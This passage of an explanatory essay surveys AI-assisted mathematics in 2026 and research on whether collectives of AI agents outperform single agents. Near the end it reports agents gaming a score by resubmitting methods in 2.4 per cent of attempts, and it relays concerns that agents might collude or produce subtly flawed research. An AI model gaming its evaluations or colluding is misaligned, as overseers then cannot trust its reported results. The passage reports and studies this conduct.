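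The best outside evidence that the release contains important mathematics is its overlap with Bloom's list. He chose those problems for their difficulty and interest before OpenAI published its solutions, so the company could not have influenced what counted as a success.

It is harder to tell how much the model relied on earlier mathematicians' work. OpenAI published ten results in August. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that OpenAI's staff helped to prepare the manuscripts but did not supply the mathematical arguments. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Stephen Miller, one of the mathematicians who wrote those papers, said that OpenAI had in effect plagiarised his research on packing balls in high-dimensional spaces. OpenAI had claimed that nobody had made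 progress on the main result for any of the problems in at least a decade, but it later changed the wording.

Mathematicians often build on each other's ideas, and a new combination of known ideas can still be a discovery. But if the decisive idea in a model's result was already published, the model contributed less than it seemed to.

### Ten Balabans

Later in October, OpenAI claimed that its model had solved half of another Millennium problem. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and the model's proof shows that the theory makes mathematical sense without approximations. The other half of the problem, about the masses of the particles the theory predicts, remains open.

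Five outside physicists checked the Lean statement and said on 10 November that they were satisfied it matched the problem. They said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released.

The proof extends Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official statement of the problem, said complexity was the only obvious obstacle Balaban had faced. "If there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s", he said in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

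If Witten is right, this problem needed more people with a rare skill and the patience for a very long argument, rather than a new kind of mind. Humanity had one such person, and machines can now supply the equivalent of many more. Witten guesses that a solution to the other half is still far off, because nobody has done for it what Balaban did for the first.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it implies that the frequency of prime numbers follows a known formula as closely as possible. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

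Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. He wrote that he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, and he admitted he was not yet an expert in those parts.

The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had accepted every step. James Maynard of Oxford, another Fields medallist, put the chance that the proof was correct at 98 or 99 per cent. However, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that nobody outside the team had yet said they had checked that the Lean statement matched the Riemann hypothesis. Checking this should be a fairly small job because the hypothesis is short, even though the proof is enormous.

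Alpöge and Buckmaster also posted a 79-page paper that day, claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force, which would be a stronger result than OpenAI's. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, nobody outside the team had checked it. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* adds that a numerical certificate that the proof depends on was not yet public.

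Hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician revealed that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Masullo had shared it with colleagues months earlier, and mathematicians are still checking it. If the proof is correct, one person had already solved a problem that seemed beyond all of humanity. The unsolved-problem test can therefore overstate a machine's achievement, because someone may already have an unpublished solution.

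Even so, it is hard to explain away so many results in one year. They come from many branches of mathematics, and several are on problems that strong mathematicians had worked on for decades. The machines have gone well beyond repeating what people wrote. But all these problems had precise statements and a way to check the answer. Understanding AI suggests that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

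The results also add less to humanity's collective capability when people can't understand them. A mathematician can safely use a theorem that Lean has checked without understanding its proof, but must understand the proof to apply its method to another problem. After the unit distance result in May, related techniques solved other problems within days. No person can yet reuse the methods in 17 million lines of code this way, though another machine might be able to.

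## Collectives of AI agents

Some researchers think intelligence will go far beyond its present level through collectives of AI agents, like the roughly 10,000 that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, rather than through one extremely intelligent machine.

### A society instead of a single mind

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), an essay in *Science*, is the fullest statement of this view. It calls the idea of a single machine that improves itself until it far surpasses everyone else "almost certainly wrong". The essay makes a historical claim, a claim about today's AI models and a prediction, and each needs its own evidence.

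Evans and colleagues argue that earlier jumps in intelligence came from new kinds of social group rather than better brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let people coordinate for longer than a lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the whole economy, so in their view the system was more intelligent than he was. The argument fits the past 45,000 years well, because collective capability grew enormously while brains stayed much the same. It fits earlier periods less well. The essay's first example is that primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, but primates in larger groups also tend to have larger brains.

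One claim is that something like a group discussion already takes place inside today's models and makes them better at reasoning.

Evans and colleagues predict that the next jump in intelligence will come from eight billion people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy a different part and combine the results, and the copies could do the same. The researchers want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. A court works because everyone knows what a judge and a jury do, whoever fills those roles, and the researchers think large groups of agents will need similarly well-understood roles.

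This prediction doesn't follow from the history. Nobody could upgrade people's brains, so better organisation was the only quick way to improve, whereas developers can upgrade a model and reorganise its copies at the same time. The prediction is also hard to disprove, because someone could describe 10,000 copies of one model as a society or as one mind running in many places. If such copies did nearly all of a country's research without people, both Evans and colleagues and those who expected a single superintelligence could claim to have been right.

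The network scientist Petter Holme, who admires Evans's work, replied in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He points out that groups can also become collectively stupid. Science yields less and less for each extra unit of effort, which he takes as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't scale well. He suggests that humanity may have reached its present knowledge because its collective intelligence exceeded its collective stupidity, but that the two may now balance, so that neither people nor agents trained on that knowledge can get much further. He doesn't claim to know whether this is true. He wants researchers to find out before going ahead, and to stop relying on analogies with human society, since AI may soon stop resembling it. He also distrusts promises of breakthroughs from people with a stake in them. The essay lists Google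 among the affiliations of all three authors.

The mathematical results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the idea that progress has hit a wall, at least in mathematics. Science may be slowing because its problems are getting harder, not because scientists are getting collectively stupider. But Holme is right about the analogy. Researchers can test directly whether AI agents gain from working together.

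### Arguments inside one model

The essay's main evidence is *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas also worked on. It examines reasoning models, which are models trained to write out their working, often at length, before they answer. The researchers gave two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and four ordinary models 8,262 problems in subjects such as mathematics, science and logic.

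Another language model then counted four kinds of conversational behaviour in the working: asking a question and answering it, switching to a different approach, contradicting an earlier statement, and reconciling conflicting views. The share of solutions containing questions and answers was 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built from the same base, and the share containing a switch of approach was 21 points higher. Both figures are adjusted for the greater length of reasoning models' output. In the working for one chemistry problem, the judging model identified five separate "perspectives", including a sceptical one that repeatedly re-examined the assumptions.

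To check the judge, the researchers gave it transcripts of real debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated with the true number at 0.86, and in debates between two people it assigned 82 per cent of the text to the right speaker. This shows that the judge can separate the speakers in a real conversation, but not that a model's reasoning has more than one participant.

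The researchers also changed the behaviour in a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", in conversation, and strengthened it while the model played Countdown, a game in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. The model's success rate on 1,024 problems rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. Suppressing the pattern instead lowered the rate to 23.8 per cent. Strengthening other, randomly chosen conversational patterns helped much less, though still about 4 percentage points more than strengthening patterns unrelated to conversation.

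In another experiment, a small model learned to play Countdown, with rewards only for correct answers in the right format. Its success rate rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent, and it began to question and contradict itself more. Other models first studied worked solutions written as either dialogues or monologues, with the same problems and correct answers in both. The models that studied dialogues then learned faster. In one pair, the dialogue model reached 40 per cent when the monologue model had levelled off at around 18 per cent.

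These experiments are good evidence that small models reason better when they generate an internal debate. Evans and colleagues go further and write that internal conversation causally accounts for the advantage of leading reasoning models on hard tasks. But the evidence for large models is only a correlation, because the researchers changed the behaviour only in small ones. They tested those small models mostly on one arithmetic game.

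The gain may also have little to do with conversation. Strengthening the surprise pattern made the model check its result against the target almost six more times per problem, and checking is a large part of Countdown. The model might check its work in a conversational style only because it learned from human text. Kim, Lai and colleagues estimate that checking and similar habits explain only about a fifth of the improvement, but the estimate depends on how well the judging model counted them.

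Calling this a society adds little to the description. The "voices" have no separate memories or knowledge, since one model produces all of them and each can draw on everything written so far. Someone who argues both sides of a decision in their head does something similar. Kim, Lai and colleagues take no position on whether the model's reasoning is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind imagining such a discussion. Either way, the finding counts against the prediction in Science, because there is less reason to build a society of models if a single model can get the benefits of debate by itself.

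### How agents differ from human colleagues

When agents do work together, they have some large advantages over people. Developers can copy a skilled model immediately, whereas people have to teach each other. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) adds that agents can exchange information very quickly, and that one coordinator could deal with every member of a large group without layers of managers. Copies of one model are also less likely to pursue conflicting aims than human colleagues, who compete for pay and promotion.

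Each of these advantages has a drawback. Perfect copying stops progress in Henrich's model of culture, and copies of an AI model likewise improve on each other only if they try different things and a person or program can tell which worked. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them may soon help almost not at all. Shared aims can also be a problem if they are bad. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents might collude and that it could be hard to establish which of them was responsible.

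Agents can communicate quickly and still not share everything they know. An agent's knowledge of its task is mostly in the record of what it has read and done. To share that knowledge with another agent, it has to write a message, which is usually much shorter than the record. The second agent may therefore lack a detail that turns out to matter, as a human colleague might.

### Teams against single agents

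In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested whether the advantages of teams outweigh the disadvantages. They compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the simplest kind, agents worked independently and a program joined their answers. In the second, a coordinator assigned and checked the work. In the third, the agents debated as equals until they agreed. The fourth was a hybrid, with a coordinator and agents who could also talk to each other. Single agents and teams all used the same prompts and tools.

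| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (coordinator) |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% (debate) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (debate) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's official filings and a third assesses the effect on its operations. In Minecraft, however, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check supplies that every agent could already see, so only the third agent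 did necessary work. Independent agents did even worse in Minecraft, succeeding 17 per cent of the time. Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of team, the teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents.

For the same amount of text generated, a single agent completed about three times as many tasks as a team with a coordinator and five times as many as a hybrid team. Turns also increased faster than the number of agents. By Kim, Gu and colleagues' formula, going from five agents to ten would roughly triple the number of turns.

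The researchers suggest, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents tends to make results worse when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. Office tasks were an exception, as a single agent succeeded 63 per cent of the time but teams that debated did slightly better. The rule also comes from only six sets of tasks, and when the researchers allowed for this, the statistical term behind the 45 per cent figure was no longer reliable. However, the rule did match 94 per cent of the cases in the two sets they added later.

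In the same paper, independent teams failed tasks only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The paper also reports that these teams amplify errors 17.2 times, but that figure estimates the extra work that mistakes cause, not the increase in failed tasks.

The teams may even have had an unfair advantage. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that Kim, Gu and colleagues matched average budgets but describe no fixed limit on how much text each attempt could use. Single agents averaged about 7 turns, while teams with a coordinator averaged almost 28.

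Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, matched the amount of reasoning more strictly. They used questions that require several linked facts, such as where the director of a particular film was born. Across three families of models, single agents did as well as teams or better. Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory. Let D be everything one agent has read, M its message to a second agent, and A the correct answer. Then

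I(A; M) ≤ I(A; D)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The message can't reveal more about the answer than the documents did, so a second agent that sees only the message is at best no worse off.

This assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of everything it reads. Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when the single agent doesn't, or when the teams can use more computation. The inequality also doesn't account for effort. A note giving the page number of an answer contains far less information than the book, but it saves the reader from reading the whole book.

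Later comparisons have mostly had similar results. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a single agent with a team of three roles, after an automated search had improved both. With the same number of calls to the model, the team scored 1.5 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the team got two to three times as much computation, the two tied at 73.9 per cent.

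*PACE* (2026) pooled results from eight studies that compared teams of agents with a single model and made the comparison fairer, either by letting the single model answer several times or by matching budgets. The team did no better than the single model in 352 of 474 comparisons (74 per cent). On average, the team scored about 4 points lower. Comparisons from the same study aren't independent, so this is weaker evidence than 474 separate experiments would be. Only two of the studies matched budgets strictly, and in those the average gap was about 1 point.

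Mixing different models hasn't helped much so far, though it should reduce shared mistakes. In a small test of web research by Kim, Gu and colleagues, mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 points below teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members.

These comparisons measure which arrangement gets more out of a fixed budget. Someone with a large budget and little time may care more about finishing sooner. One copy would need about a century to do the same amount of work as 10,000 copies working for 88 hours. OpenAI could therefore have had a good reason to use a collective on the Navier–Stokes problem even if each copy got less done than it would have alone.

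No controlled comparison has used close to 10,000 agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested at most nine. With one older model, performance peaked at seven agents and then fell. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent used the least text in teams of about eight. In larger teams, each extra agent also made the others use more text, much as Brooks had warned about human programmers. The best team size could be very different for a task that divides into thousands of parts, such as trying many different approaches to a proof.

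### Agents as researchers

A person could finish most of these tasks in hours or less. Research takes months, and part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They found two research teams with unpublished papers and gave an agent each paper's central question, but not its methods or results. One question was about the personalities that language models can adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for analysing tables is given data unlike its training data. The agent had six days, $3,000 for running the language model and more money for experiments, and it could delegate work to other agents. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would submissions to a leading conference.

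They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had done all the engineering. They had also reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computers and run hundreds of experiments. This surprised the project's members, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck on technical errors. But the agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small, artificial datasets and gave them up when the first results were poor. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their language model budget unspent.

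Working with other agents did not prevent this. A separate agent reviewed each draft, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. Its criticisms were often correct, and many matched those of the human experts, though it mixed serious ones with trivial ones. The reviews did little good because the agents writing the papers responded by adding qualifications when they needed to start again with a better design.

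Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were marking. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to try newer models.

Agents have done much better when they had a score to improve. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) set teams of five Claude agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour and received a score, then repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The agents posted their results and code on a shared forum.

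Each test measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour a method closed, and the score was the geometric mean of the results. A method that closed 40 per cent of the gap on one test and 10 per cent on another scored √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20 per cent. A method that closed none of the gap on one test scored zero overall, so an agent could not succeed by concentrating on the easiest tests. The best methods reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour and also worked on a test the agents had never seen.

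For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human method, and they did so on all seven problems. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150.

However, the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, whereas the agents could learn from each result. Chen and colleagues also compared the best human idea with the best of roughly 150 methods from the agents, and the top score among so many was probably due in part to luck. They therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison. It shows that agents can cheaply find good methods by trying a great many, but not that they have better ideas than experienced researchers, who might have done much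 better with 150 attempts.

When Chen and colleagues removed the forum, the score for one problem fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent, which is some evidence that working together helps. They ran each version only once, so the drop may be due to chance. We also can't tell from this result whether five agents with a forum would beat one agent given five times as long.

The agents made very similar choices. For the problem of agreeing with users, 98 per cent of the methods used the same basic approach, which a well-known paper had already suggested. For another problem, the figure was 95 per cent. This similarity didn't seem to hurt, since exploring a wider range of ideas was not associated with better scores. It could matter more for a problem whose solution lies outside the existing literature.

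Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance. They could catch this because they knew exactly what the score was supposed to measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry that in research that is much harder to judge, agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor people notice. Adding more agents of the same kind would help little, because they would probably miss the same errors.

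### General ability spread over a network

A collective might matter even if each agent in it is limited. Tomašev and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system that can perform any task people can routinely perform. They think AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that have different skills and are not generally intelligent on their own. In their example, one agent finds a company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse trends, and a coordinator turns the results into a report that none of them could have produced alone.

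Tomašev and colleagues' main argument is economic. The most capable model is too expensive for many jobs, so companies use cheaper ones that are good enough, and developers adapt these to particular kinds of work. Shared communication standards already let agents find and use each other's tools. If this continues, a network could become generally capable without anyone planning it, either gradually or suddenly when someone adds a better coordinator. The researchers worry that nobody would notice, since developers usually test one model at a time.

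The results of Kim, Gu and colleagues support part of this, since teams helped most on financial analysis. But the agents in those teams usually ran on the same model and had the same tools, so the gain came from dividing the work and is little evidence of whether agents with different skills add up to something more general. Single models have also become less limited since Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could not reliably complete programming tasks that take a person three hours. By May 2026, METR's estimate for one of Anthropic's models was at least 16 hours. If one model can soon do nearly everything, companies may still use networks to save money, but general ability would not have appeared in a network first.

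Tomašev and colleagues suggest identifying a patchwork AGI by looking for a network that routinely solves problems none of its members can solve, across a wide enough range of subjects. Human help complicates this test, because a network that can consult human experts can already do almost anything a person can. Tomašev and colleagues would still call such a network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs or physical work. A network that met this standard would match what people can routinely do, which is far less than a superintelligence could do.
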